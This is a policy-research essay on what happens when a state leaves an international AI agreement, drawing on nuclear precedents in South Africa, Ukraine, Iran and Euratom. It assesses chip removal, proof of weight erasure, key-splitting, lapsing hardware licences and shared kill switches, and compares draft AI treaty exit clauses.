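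In 1992 the inspectors found discrepancies in South Africa's uranium-235 balance. They used many thousands of the pilot plant's operating records, including those from shutdowns, to estimate how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made. By September 1993 they had concluded that the declared amount was consistent with that estimate. They also compared identification numbers on surviving bomb parts with the weapons' logbooks. Some gaps remained because nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into the experimental devices.

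The IAEA took much longer to reach full confidence. The Belfer Center notes that the agency's 2010 statement, 19 years after the safeguards agreement, was the first to include South Africa among the states where it saw no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities. However, South Africa did not accept the stricter inspections needed for such a finding until 2002.

The inspectors also had to define "destroyed". They proposed counting a part as destroyed if nobody could measure its critical dimensions or recognize its function, or if restoring it would be no faster or cheaper than building a new one. They applied a similar standard to two shafts that South Africa had dug for nuclear tests, and watched workers fill them with sand and concrete.

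That definition works well for a shredded chip but badly for deleted weights. Retraining a large model might take a month on 100,000 chips, while restoring it from a hidden backup could take less than an hour. Deletion therefore meets the definition only if no copy survives, which is very hard to prove.

### Ukraine: warheads in exchange for assurances

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 of its strategic warheads were in Ukraine, according to Snopes' *Did Ukraine Give Up Its Nuclear Power Through the Budapest Memorandum?* (2022). Moscow still controlled the launch codes.

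Under the Lisbon Protocol of May 1992, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan agreed to give up nuclear weapons and join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Ukraine's parliament resisted the longest. According to OSA Archivum's *Nuclear Disarmament and the Budapest Memorandum*, the parliament approved joining in November 1994 only on condition that the nuclear powers gave Ukraine security guarantees in a legal document.

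Ukraine signed the *Memorandum on Security Assurances in Connection with Ukraine's Accession* (1994) with Russia, Britain and the United States in Budapest on 5 December. The three nuclear powers promised to respect Ukraine's independence and borders, not to use force against it, and to consult if anyone questioned these commitments, but they did not promise to defend it. Their promise to seek help from the UN Security Council covered only aggression involving nuclear weapons. The last warheads left Ukraine for Russia in 1996, and Ukraine also received fuel for its power reactors.

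Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and did not attend the consultations that Ukraine called for under the Budapest Memorandum. Ukraine registered the memorandum with the UN that October, two decades after signing it. In February 2022, Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

It is debatable whether the warheads would have deterred Russia, since Ukraine could not have launched them without first replacing the controls. The transfer removed all of the warheads from Ukraine, but it failed as a bargain because Ukraine could not get them back, while a signatory could break the promises it received in return at any time. Ukraine also gave the warheads to Russia, the country it had most reason to fear.

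A state asked to ship its AI chips abroad would probably remember this. It might accept if the chips went to a neutral country in batches and it received money or guaranteed computing time with each batch.

### Iran: uranium abroad, centrifuges in storage, concrete in a reactor

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The limits were meant to lengthen Iran's breakout time (here, the time needed to enrich enough uranium for one bomb) from two or three months to about a year.

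By January 2016 Iran had shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia. It had taken down roughly 13,000 centrifuges (the spinning machines that enrich uranium) and stored them at its Natanz site under IAEA monitoring. It had also removed the core of its Arak reactor, which could have produced plutonium for bombs, and filled the core with concrete.

The United States left the deal on 8 May 2018. The table shows when Iran first undid each step.

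| Limit or step | What Iran did after the US exit | Months after the exit |
|---|---|---|
| At most 300 kg of low-enriched uranium | Exceeded 300 kg, July 2019 | 14 |
| Enrichment to at most 3.67% | Exceeded 3.67%, July 2019; reached 60%, April 2021 | 14; 35 |
| No enrichment at the underground Fordow plant | Restarted enrichment there, November 2019 | 18 |
| Cap on the number of centrifuges | Dropped the cap, January 2020 | 20 |
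| Arak core disabled | Had not restored the reactor by June 2025 | None |

These intervals reflect politics as well as engineering. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) point out in *Governing dual-use technologies* that Iran kept complying at first and reduced its compliance as American sanctions intensified. Once it decided to exceed the uranium limit, it needed only about eight weeks to do so. Shipping uranium abroad caused little delay because the plants that made it were still running. Iran also had stored centrifuges in reserve, though it increasingly installed newer, faster models instead.

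Disabling the reactor core had the longest-lasting effect. But Iran's nuclear chief said in 2019 that the country had secretly bought spare tubes for the core, so inspectors may have watched the destruction of one set while Iran had another.

The difference between storage and destruction would matter for chips too. On the earlier figures, a leaver that gives four months' notice and has its chips in place gets a five-month lead. If the chips were in storage and took two months to reinstall, the lead would be three months. If the chips had been destroyed and took a year to replace, the other members would be ready seven months before the leaver. These delays are guesses, but they show why a treaty should specify whether surplus chips are stored or destroyed. Members would resist destroying their chips because they would be in the weaker position if another member left, as Iran was when the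 United States left the nuclear deal in 2018.

Inspections in Iran have since largely collapsed. Iran stopped applying the stricter inspection rules in February 2021 and removed many IAEA cameras in 2022. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. Facilities were hit again in the war that began on 28 February 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

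As of November 2026, Iran had not let inspectors back into the sites bombed in 2025. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, and that Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium remains unaccounted for. Inspectors had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. The IAEA still does not know exactly where that plant is or whether it holds any uranium, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran says talks on monitoring cannot go ahead under military threat, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

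The strikes wrecked the large plants, which inspectors could find and count, but left the portable material unaccounted for. Attacking the data centres of a state that has withdrawn from an AI institution could have the same result. The attack would destroy the chips, but the model weights might be stored on a drive elsewhere, and the government would have strong reasons to keep inspectors out.

### Euratom: who owns the fuel when a member leaves

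Euratom, Europe's nuclear energy community, legally owns most of the civil plutonium and enriched uranium in its member states. The companies and governments that hold this material have an unlimited right to use and consume it, so a power company can burn fuel that belongs to Euratom.

Britain gave notice in March 2017 that it would leave Euratom, under the same Article 50 procedure as for the European Union, as *BREXATOM* (2019) explains. The *Agreement on the withdrawal of the United Kingdom* (2020) set out what would happen to the material at the end of the transition period, on 31 December 2020:

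- Euratom's ownership ended, and title passed to whoever had the right to use the material. Nothing had to move.
- Where that user was an EU country or company, Euratom kept several of an owner's rights. It could, for example, require the user to deposit the material in a store that the European Commission could supervise.
- Britain had to run its own safeguards, as effective and as broad as Euratom's.
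- Britain bought Euratom's inspection equipment in the country at its book value and took over the liabilities that came with it.
- Britain had to honour promises that Euratom had made to foreign suppliers about items in the country, or agree other arrangements with them.

The handover was orderly, but it took 45 months from the notice of withdrawal, and both sides wanted it to work. Britain also already had nuclear weapons, so nobody feared that leaving would lead it to acquire them. Euratom's ownership of the material gave the negotiators a clear starting point and protected users in the remaining states, but it did not keep any material out of British hands.

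An AI agency that owned its members' shared chips would get similar benefits. Its legal ownership could stop a bank or buyer in another member state from taking the chips, and courts there could help it recover any that turned up. But a hostile government could pass a law giving itself ownership of the chips on its territory. The founding treaty should at least reverse the Brexit outcome by keeping ownership with the agency when a member withdraws, unless the remaining members agree to sell.

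### Rights to demand return

Suppliers can also keep rights over what they export. American law sets nine conditions for nuclear cooperation agreements with countries that do not have nuclear weapons, although the president can waive them. One condition gives the United States a right to demand its material and equipment back if the buyer explodes a nuclear device or ends its IAEA safeguards agreement (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026, *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*). The right also covers plutonium or enriched uranium that the buyer has produced using them.

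There seems to be no public count of how often suppliers have used such rights, and no well-known case in which a supplier recovered a reactor or its fuel against the holder's wishes. India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, but the reactor stayed there and ran until 2010. KEDO, the organization building the two power reactors promised to North Korea, could not recover its construction vehicles when its last workers left in 2006.

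Voluntary returns of nuclear material are common. The United States and Russia have taken back several tonnes of highly enriched uranium from research reactors abroad, often supplying safer fuel in exchange. For AI chips, a similar trade seems more promising than a right of return alone. The agency could offer a departing member a refund for each chip it sends back before its exit takes effect, and cut off spare parts and software updates if it sends none.

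### Safeguards that continue after an exit

A supplier that cannot get its equipment back may still be able to have it inspected. The United States also requires that safeguards on the items it supplies continue in perpetuity. There is a precedent in Pakistan, which never joined the NPT. In 1976, Canada stopped supporting the reactor it had sold to Pakistan, but the IAEA went on inspecting it for decades under an agreement specific to that reactor.

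The NPT's safeguards cover all of a country's nuclear material, but they lapse automatically if the country leaves the treaty (Goldschmidt 2015). North Korea is the only country to have left. After it first gave notice of withdrawal in 1993, the Security Council could have required it to give up weapons-related material or to stay in the treaty until the dispute was settled, according to the Acronym Institute, but ordered neither. *Dealing Preventively with NPT Withdrawal* (Goldschmidt 2020) warns that further withdrawals, by countries such as Iran, could seriously weaken the system.

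Several governments have tried to close this gap. In 2008 the United States and South Korea proposed that a state leaving the NPT should return or eliminate the nuclear material and equipment it had acquired as a member, and that the Security Council should keep safeguards in place there. A former American official describes the proposal in New Paradigms Forum's *What Like-Minded States Can do to Deter Withdrawal from the NPT*. The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, a group of twelve states without nuclear weapons, has likewise argued that a state that leaves should still observe safeguards on material it already had. In 2009 the Security Council urged suppliers to put such terms into their export contracts but did not make them compulsory for every state.

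An AI agreement could copy the reactor-specific model by attaching a separate inspection contract to each shipment of chips. The contract would last until the chips were scrapped, even if the buyer withdrew from the agreement. It should make withdrawal itself a trigger for returning the chips. The American condition refers to a state that "terminates or abrogates" its safeguards agreement, and a state whose safeguards had merely lapsed might argue that it had done neither.

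Such a contract would not force a government to admit inspectors. But Pakistan had reasons to keep admitting them, including that it wanted to buy other nuclear equipment abroad. A state that still needed foreign chips might keep admitting inspectors too, while one that made its own would have much less reason to.

### How far chips and weights resemble uranium

Like nuclear material, AI chips have both civil and military uses, take a great deal of capital to produce and come in measurable quantities (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Scher and colleagues think it is practical to verify limits on training because a large run needs thousands of expensive, specialized chips. Even a 16-chip cluster, which their draft would allow outside monitored sites, cost about $500,000 in 2025.

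Chips may even be easier to control at the source than uranium. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), the supply chain for advanced chips is highly concentrated, while uranium sources and processing equipment are relatively spread out. But Ansari warns that controls built into chips could take years to develop and deploy, and that chip manufacturing may have spread to more countries by then.

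| | Bomb-grade uranium | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Making more** | Takes an enrichment plant | Takes an advanced chip factory | Takes a copy command |
| **Counting** | Possible, with measurement error | Possible, one by one | Only for known copies |
| **Detection at a distance** | Some radiation, easy to shield | Heat and power use while running | Nothing to detect |
| **Loss of value over time** | Almost none | Large within a few years | Large if better models appear |
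| **Effect of sending it abroad** | The holder has less | The holder has less | None if the holder keeps a copy |

Inspectors can count chips exactly, but working out how much computation the chips have done is harder. Using the earlier figures, 100,000 chips running at 40% of their maximum speed perform about 1.26 × 10^27 operations in a year. If they actually ran at 43%, they would have performed nearly 10^26 more, enough for a forbidden training run. This uncertainty is similar to the error in South Africa's uranium waste. Detailed logs could reduce it, so members should have to preserve them even if they delete the models.

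Chips also lose value with age much faster than uranium does. A right to recover chips after a five-year legal dispute would be worth little. A state that put its chips in storage under a treaty would lose much of their value even if it later got them back, so it would want compensation early on.

Model weights are mostly not comparable to nuclear material. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) finds no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of model weights, which lets someone with moderate expertise skip the expensive training. Ansari mentions that frontier models can take up terabytes, which may make unauthorized copying somewhat easier to notice than with smaller files. Weights might be more like a germ culture than uranium, since anyone who keeps one vial can grow more. South Africa had biological and chemical weapons programmes as well as a nuclear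 one, and *Lessons learned from dismantlement of South Africa's biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons* notes that only the dismantlement of the nuclear programme was internationally verified.

The lessons about removal, storage, disabling and return therefore apply only to chips. Legal title can also cover weights, but it mainly provides grounds for suing someone who uses a stolen copy in a country whose courts cooperate. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history and argues that learning which nuclear policies would not work for AI is useful in itself. One example would be a clause ordering a departing member to "return" its weights, which could make the other members feel safer without taking anything away from the departing member.

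Continued inspection of a former member's chips would give the remaining members some indirect control over the model weights it had copied. If inspectors counted 1,000 chips, for example, the remaining members would know roughly how much work the copied model could do. They would not know what that work was, and some dangerous uses, such as help with designing a weapon, might need very few chips.

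## Technical research on weights and chips after an exit

A former member can turn inspectors away, so researchers have looked for technical measures that would keep working without its cooperation. The measures governments could use today are mostly old-fashioned, such as shipping chips abroad, and they need the former member's help. Most measures that would restrain an unwilling state still exist only as designs.

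### Deleting weights

Watching a technician overwrite a drive is a weak check on deletion. Cryptographers have developed a more rigorous one, called a proof of secure erasure. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) explains the simplest form. The inspector's computer sends the device enough random data to fill its memory, then requests randomly chosen blocks of it. A device that returns the correct blocks must have stored the random data, which leaves no room for what was there before.

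A device could cheat by passing the questions to a second computer. Earlier protocols therefore required inspectors to isolate the device, for example in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. Bursuc and colleagues instead time each answer, because a more distant computer cannot reply fast enough. They proved that three protocols of this kind are secure.

These protocols are meant to clear malicious software off small, cheap devices. In *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025) ran seven protocols on three microcontrollers, each with at most 440 kilobytes of memory. The slower devices took several seconds. The two-terabyte model from the earlier example is more than four million times the size of the largest device's memory.

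Some of the guarantees also cover only part of a device's memory. In one example from Gil-Pons and colleagues, a protocol proves the erasure of 90% of an 8-kilobyte memory, with at most a one-in-a-thousand chance that cheating goes undetected. A data centre with 100,000 chips of 80 gigabytes each has 8 petabytes of chip memory, not counting its drives. If erasure were unproven for 10% of that memory, that portion could hold 400 copies of the model, at 2 terabytes each.

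Better protocols might fix this, but they would still cover only one machine at one moment. A state with a copy elsewhere could pass the test honestly, so evidence of hidden copies would have to come mainly from people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance, including whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. These three need little new technology, but whistleblowing works better the more people a violation requires, and copying a file may require only one. An AI agreement could at least provide for interviews with everyone who has had access to the weights, held during the notice period while the state must still admit inspectors.

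A duty to delete would also have to cover models derived from the shared one. Ansari describes distillation, in which a developer uses a large model to train a cheaper one that keeps much of its ability. A member could distil the shared model and then delete the original in front of inspectors. It could also train a copy a little further, typically using less than 1% of the original training computation, so that the file no longer matched the one inspectors sought.

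Staff take knowledge with them too. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research. They also cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed for a given ability by a factor of 7.2. An engineer who remembered an unpublished method with the same effect could shorten a 29-day training run to four days. Published methods give a departing member no lead over the other members, because everyone has them, but they do help states that never joined.

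### Splitting the key

Members could avoid relying on deletion if none of them ever held a usable copy of the weights. The joint project would encrypt the weights and use a technique called secret sharing to split the key among the members.

In a small version, the key is 7 and any two of three members can recover it. The project picks a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each member one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two members can draw the line and read off the 7. One member alone learns nothing about the key, because a line through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use very large numbers and a slightly different arithmetic. To require six parts, the project uses a curve of degree five, which takes six points to determine.

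Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes such a lock, if technically feasible, for a project with nine founding members. Two-thirds of them, or six, would have to agree to unlock the model. The lock is mainly meant to stop the United States, which would host half the computing power, from taking the model for itself. The table assumes that both sides have the encrypted file and that the departing members pool their parts.

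| Members that leave | Can the others unlock the model? | Can the leavers unlock it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Yes | No |
| 4 or 5 | No | No |
| 6 or more | No | Yes |

If four members leave with their parts, the remaining five can no longer use the model. A threshold of five would prevent this deadlock, since one side would always have enough parts, but a breakaway group of five could take the model. With a threshold of four, both sides could unlock it after a five–four split. Deadlock may be the least bad outcome if the founders mainly fear a race, but not if hospitals and power grids have come to depend on the model.

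### Issuing new parts

After a departure, the remaining members can replace their parts of the key with new ones that do not combine with the old. *Pivot* (2026), a protocol for servers that jointly hold a key, shows how to do this without ever assembling the key. Each old holder in a group large enough to meet the threshold splits its part into pieces and sends one piece to every new holder. Each new holder combines the pieces it receives into a new part. The group can change its threshold at the same time, so after three of nine members leave, the remaining six might require four of the six new parts.

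Issuing new parts takes as many old holders as unlocking the model does, so if four members have already left, the remaining five can do neither. The founding agreement should therefore require the exchange during the notice period, while the departing members still have to cooperate. A resentful member could sabotage the exchange by splitting a false part, which would change the key, so the protocol requires each holder to prove that its pieces come from its real part.

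Members must also destroy their old parts, because these can still be used to recover the key. Suppose three members leave and the other six receive new parts. The leavers have three old parts and need three more. If three of the remaining members kept theirs, the leavers could steal or buy them and recover the key. Nobody can prove that no copy of an old part survives, but the scheme is safe as long as at least four of the six remaining members destroy theirs, even if the others secretly keep theirs.

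### Weights in use

None of this protects weights that a data centre has already decrypted. The chips need the decrypted weights in their memory to answer a request, and the host state controls the building.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out a possible remedy. The weights would stay encrypted except inside the AI chip, which would run only approved code and sit in a shielded rack. Existing hardware cannot yet do all of this. Ansari reported in April 2026 that the protected mode on AI chips did not yet cover work spread over several chips, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. Large models have to be spread in this way, since a two-terabyte model needs at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Ansari also quotes a warning that these features do not protect a chip's operation from physical attack, which a hostile host could attempt.

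Monitoring the data centre's connection to the outside world would help against covert theft of the weights. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes checking all traffic through that connection. But *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) points out that an operator can hide messages even in fully monitored traffic. It demonstrates that a verifier can predict a model's exact outputs on several generations of Nvidia chips, which should leave less room to hide messages in those outputs.

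A simple rule may protect shared models better. The agreement could require the project to stop running them on a member's territory on the day that member gives notice, and to clear the chips' memory while inspectors are still there. This would not recover a copy the member had already made, but a member that wanted one would have to make it before giving notice.

### Removing or destroying chips

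*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that inspectors at a data centre would find no physical trace that distinguishes permitted computations from forbidden ones. Removing the chips avoids this problem.

Governments could already track chips as they are moved. Inspectors would check each chip against a register, seal the chips in containers and count them again on arrival. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think counting could begin immediately if states allowed access, and that physical access can often replace technology that does not exist yet.

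Chips that never entered the register are the weak point. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Researchers traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, they attributed about 1.1 million to China and the rest to a mix of small companies and unknown owners. Many of these chips are probably in ordinary use, but Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

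Satellites help find only the larger data centres. A classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten cite found every data centre above 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100s) in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. A departing state might therefore hand over 100,000 declared chips and keep 10,000 hidden ones. A prohibited training run would then take nearly ten months instead of one.

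Missing chips would also cause false alarms, since a chip absent from its rack may be broken rather than smuggled. Inspectors could reduce these false alarms by collecting every failed chip from the start. Where the chips are stored matters too, because a country that stores a rival's chips could decide to use them.

Destroying chips avoids that risk, and shredding them requires no research. A state could cheat by handing over broken or obsolete chips in place of working ones, so inspectors would have to test a random sample first. Scher and colleagues suggest that if states decommissioned both the existing chips and their supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Their plan does not go this far because they want people to keep using current AI. Destruction suits reductions that all members have agreed to make, but it is a poor penalty for a suspected breach because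 a government that turned out to be innocent could not get its chips back.

### Chips in other countries

Founders could also put the chips outside the countries most likely to leave, so that the host country could cut off a departing member's access. This needs no new technology. Forethought proposes distributing the project's data centres among the founding members.

Placing chips abroad is a safeguard only if the country using them leaves and the country hosting them stays. If the United States left the project Forethought describes, half of the project's chips would be on American soil. The founders could choose small neutral countries as hosts instead, but a stronger state could pressure or bribe those countries. Hosts could also threaten to cut off members' access to the chips during an unrelated dispute, and members could mistake a power failure for such a threat.

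A member could defeat the arrangement more quietly by building data centres at home before giving notice of withdrawal. Dividing chips among several hosts would not reliably stop a group of them from training a model together. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, though it is unclear whether this approach can keep up with the most advanced models.

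### Licences that lapse

A licence requirement built into chips would restrain a state that had left without anyone having to remove the chips on site or a host having to disconnect them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares such a licence to a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of work. Once the chip has done that work, it stops or slows down until its operator obtains another licence, which an agency could refuse to issue to the departed state. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) says this can work even for chips with no internet connection, since people can carry the licences in by hand.

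Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives a detailed design. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits, and each circuit would control one essential step in the chip's work:

1. When the chip starts up, the circuit's allowance is zero and it blocks its step.
2. The circuit generates a random number, which the chip's operator sends to the licensor.
3. The licensor signs the number with a secret key and returns it as a licence.
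4. The circuit checks the signature and raises its allowance, which falls with every operation.

Each licence is valid for only one random number, so the operator cannot use it twice. Petrie estimates that 10,000 of these circuits would take up about 0.5% of a chip like the H100. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the nearby computing circuits.

Ansari places this design among mechanisms that are plausible but have no working prototype, and cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and that enough of the new chips would take another four years to spread. If work had begun in April 2026, enough chips would be in use between late 2031 and 2034. Petrie's earlier *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) sought a mechanism that could be deployed within a year, ideally through a software update to chips already sold. But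 owners could refuse the update, as Scher and colleagues note about such updates in general.

A related design, in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), seals the AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that checks what it does. Tampering with the enclosure would erase the secret keys inside and could also permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses. The designers keep this response separate from the second processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely, though a faulty sensor might destroy a chip by accident. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that the second processor should ideally have a reliable clock, so that a licence could expire on a date as well as after a set amount of work. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips.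 In 2026 Ansari still considered the general design to be at the research stage.

A state could get around such controls by stealing the signing key, corrupting the manufacture of the chips, or keeping a large stock of ordinary chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* also mentions moving a powerful model to hardware outside the system. Ansari doubts that even a government with specialized laboratories could alter thousands of chips one by one, and considers a flaw planted during design or manufacture the more serious threat. For now, ordinary chips are the bigger problem because millions already exist.

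Accidents could also stop the chips. If the licensor lost every copy of its key, all of them would eventually stop permanently, and a broken connection could stop them temporarily. Petrie suggests keeping backups in several places and issuing licences that last for days, so that couriers have time to deliver new ones. Longer licences protect better against accidents but help a state that leaves. If a state with 100,000 chips renewed a 30-day licence just before its exit, it could still complete a training run of 10^26 operations. A three-day licence would allow only about a tenth of that run.

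### Switches held by several states

Whoever issues the licences could shut down another country's AI industry. Ansari expects states that import chips to resist giving the few producing countries that power. The usual proposal is to require several governments to approve each licence, but this is even less developed than the licences themselves. Ansari calls joint control of training runs "speculative", with no prototype and no settled answer to who would sign, how they would manage the keys, or what happens if a government does not reply.

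If a licence needed the approval of all nine members, any one of them could stop everyone's chips by refusing to sign. If it needed six, any four could. Forethought proposes something more direct, kill switches in the project's data centres to which the leaders of all founding members have access. Suppose each of nine governments could use the switch alone, and each had a 2% chance every year of using it wrongly. The chance of at least one wrongful shutdown would be about 17% a year:

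1 − 0.98^9 ≈ 0.17.

Baker and colleagues advise caution with any verification tool that can also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve its use for enforcement. That would make a wrongful shutdown much less likely, but members who disagree might fail to act against a real breach.

A departing member also has to lose its say over everyone else's licences. In Petrie's main design, the number that a chip uses to check signatures is permanently wired into it. If every government had its own number in the chips, a departing member's number would stay for as long as the chips worked. Members could instead split a single signing key among themselves, as they would for model weights. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) describes a way for a group to sign jointly and periodically refresh the parts of its key, so that a thief would have to collect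 enough parts from the same period. A protocol like the one in *Pivot* could then move the key to the remaining members without changing the chips.

The nine-member table would also apply here, but the consequences would be harsher. If four members left before the others had issued new parts, nobody could sign a licence, and every chip in the system would stop once its allowance ran out. If six members left, they could license their own chips and refuse licences to the other three.

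Cutting a site's electricity is a cruder way to shut down chips. Koopmanschap and Barten treat it as the reliable last resort, because one operator can turn off all the chips in a building at once. But the agency must control the site, because the host can turn the power back on once inspectors have left.

### Prototypes and paper designs

Most recent experiments on AI chips study how to check the chips' work rather than how to stop it. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) recorded the electric current that an Nvidia H200 drew during training, serving and other work. The recordings included training hidden inside work the operator had declared as serving. Such tools could help inspectors confirm that a withdrawing state still respects the cap during its notice period, but Baker and colleagues expect that technical checks will remain possible to evade unless there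 is substantial further research.

The table includes these checks for comparison.

| Measure | State of the technology | Does it work if the leaver refuses to cooperate? |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of erasure | Tested on small microcontrollers | No |
| Splitting the key to the weights | Published protocols; protection during use still incomplete | Yes, while the weights stay encrypted |
| Removing or destroying chips | Possible now | No |
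| Chips in other countries | Possible now | Yes, if the host stays in |
| Licences that lapse | Detailed designs | Yes, on chips built for it |
| Licences that several states approve | Concept without a prototype | Yes, on chips built for it |
| Checking chips' current or outputs | Experiments on real AI chips | No |

An agreement signed in the next few years would therefore have to rely mainly on where the chips are and on what members do before an exit takes effect. The founders could require members' new chips to include licence circuits once these work, but chips already installed would remain outside the system for years.

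### Wear and obsolescence

A state that cannot buy new chips after leaving an institution slowly loses the ones it has as they fail. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a failure rate of 0.3 a year, based on the Titan supercomputer, whose graphics chips lasted 2.8 years on average. At that rate, the share still working after t years is e^(−0.3t), or 41% after three years and 22% after five.

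The true decline may be slower, because many of Titan's original chips failed unusually early and their replacements lasted longer. *Towards Sustainable Large Language Model Serving* (2025) treats five years as a typical lifespan for data-centre equipment. But chip failures disrupt large training runs even while most chips still work. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), a study of failures in a system that includes Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, projects that larger systems would need 5–20% spare capacity to handle failures. A departing member with no supply of replacement chips would have to set aside some of its working chips as spares.

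As its chips wear out, a state that has left will lose computing power only if the remaining members can keep it from getting new ones. The concentrated supply chain makes this easier, since one company makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, three make the specialized memory, and one fabricates almost all advanced AI processors. This concentration would help much less if the departing state had its own advanced chip factories.

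Better methods also offset the loss of chips. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the number of operations needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that trend continued for five years, the leaver's 22,000 surviving chips could achieve as much as 5.4 million could with the original methods. If chips wear out at a rate of 0.3 a year, the state's ability to train models declines only if its methods improve by less than a factor of about 1.35 a year. Without strict limits on research, the remaining chips could become more dangerous each year even as their number fell.

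## What draft AI agreements say about leaving and ending

Chips that could restrain a state after it leaves an agreement have mostly not been built, so what the agreement requires of members before they leave matters a great deal. Three proposals published between November 2025 and June 2026 handle withdrawal or dissolution very differently.

Scher and colleagues drafted a full treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, which they define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Writing for Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill sketched a treaty that would set up a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can. Finke worked out how an agreement that caps training should loosen and end, but did not draft a treaty.

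| | Scher and colleagues | Finke | Forethought |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Halt progress towards superintelligence | Cap training until it is safe to go further | Build AGI jointly |
| **Duration** | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible two more | Interim, until five years after AGI or 2045 |
| **Grounds for leaving** | Supreme interests | Extraordinary events | No clause |
| **Notice** | 12 months | 4 months | No clause |
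| **Duties of the leaver** | Give up or disable chip clusters and chip-making equipment | None proposed | No clause |
| **Closing the body** | No clause | No procedure | No clause |

### A leaver that has to disarm

In the treaty by Scher and colleagues, an Executive Council decides by consensus. Its first members are the United States and China. A Coalition Technical Body tracks chips and inspects data centres.

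Article XV lets a state leave under the same supreme-interests clause as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but requires twelve months' notice instead of three. During that year, the state must help the technical body and the council members certify that it will be unable to train or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves. It must permanently disable every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, along with assets such as advanced chip-making machines, or move them out of its territory and into the control of someone the council approves.

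After a state leaves, the remaining members may still take "Protective Actions" against it if there is credible evidence that it is trying to develop superintelligence. These actions range from cyberattacks and the seizure of chips to military strikes.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these exit duties "go beyond what we readily find in the historical record". They cite one precedent for acting against a former member, the sanctions the UN imposed on North Korea in 2006, after the country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That precedent is weak for the United States and China, which could veto such sanctions against themselves.

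An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), proposed a ban above the same 10^24 operations but set much looser terms for leaving. A state could withdraw by giving six months' notice and stating its reasons, and it had no special duties during those months or afterwards.

The extra duties exist because one departure could set off others. In a separate post, MIRI, the research institute where Scher and colleagues work, calls departing states an "outsized risk" because members would hold most of the world's AI chips. Remaining states that have their own chips and doubt that anyone can stop a rival's project may drop the limits and join the race. They have less reason to do so if the departing state has no chips.

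Earlier provisions of the treaty also protect against a member's departure. Members need the council's approval to transfer chip-making equipment to one another, and the council must first weigh the risk that the buyer will leave. Chip sales between members have a presumption of approval, because chips last only a few years, whereas a factory could supply a former member for much longer. The council may also cap yearly chip production to keep members from stockpiling chips to use after withdrawing.

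Article XV mentions chips and chip-making machines, but not model weights. Scher and colleagues want the agreement to start before anyone has trained a catastrophically dangerous model. If such a model already existed, they write, governments would have to control its use as well as further training. An agreement signed after such a model had been trained would need a clause on weights, though that clause could do little about hidden copies.

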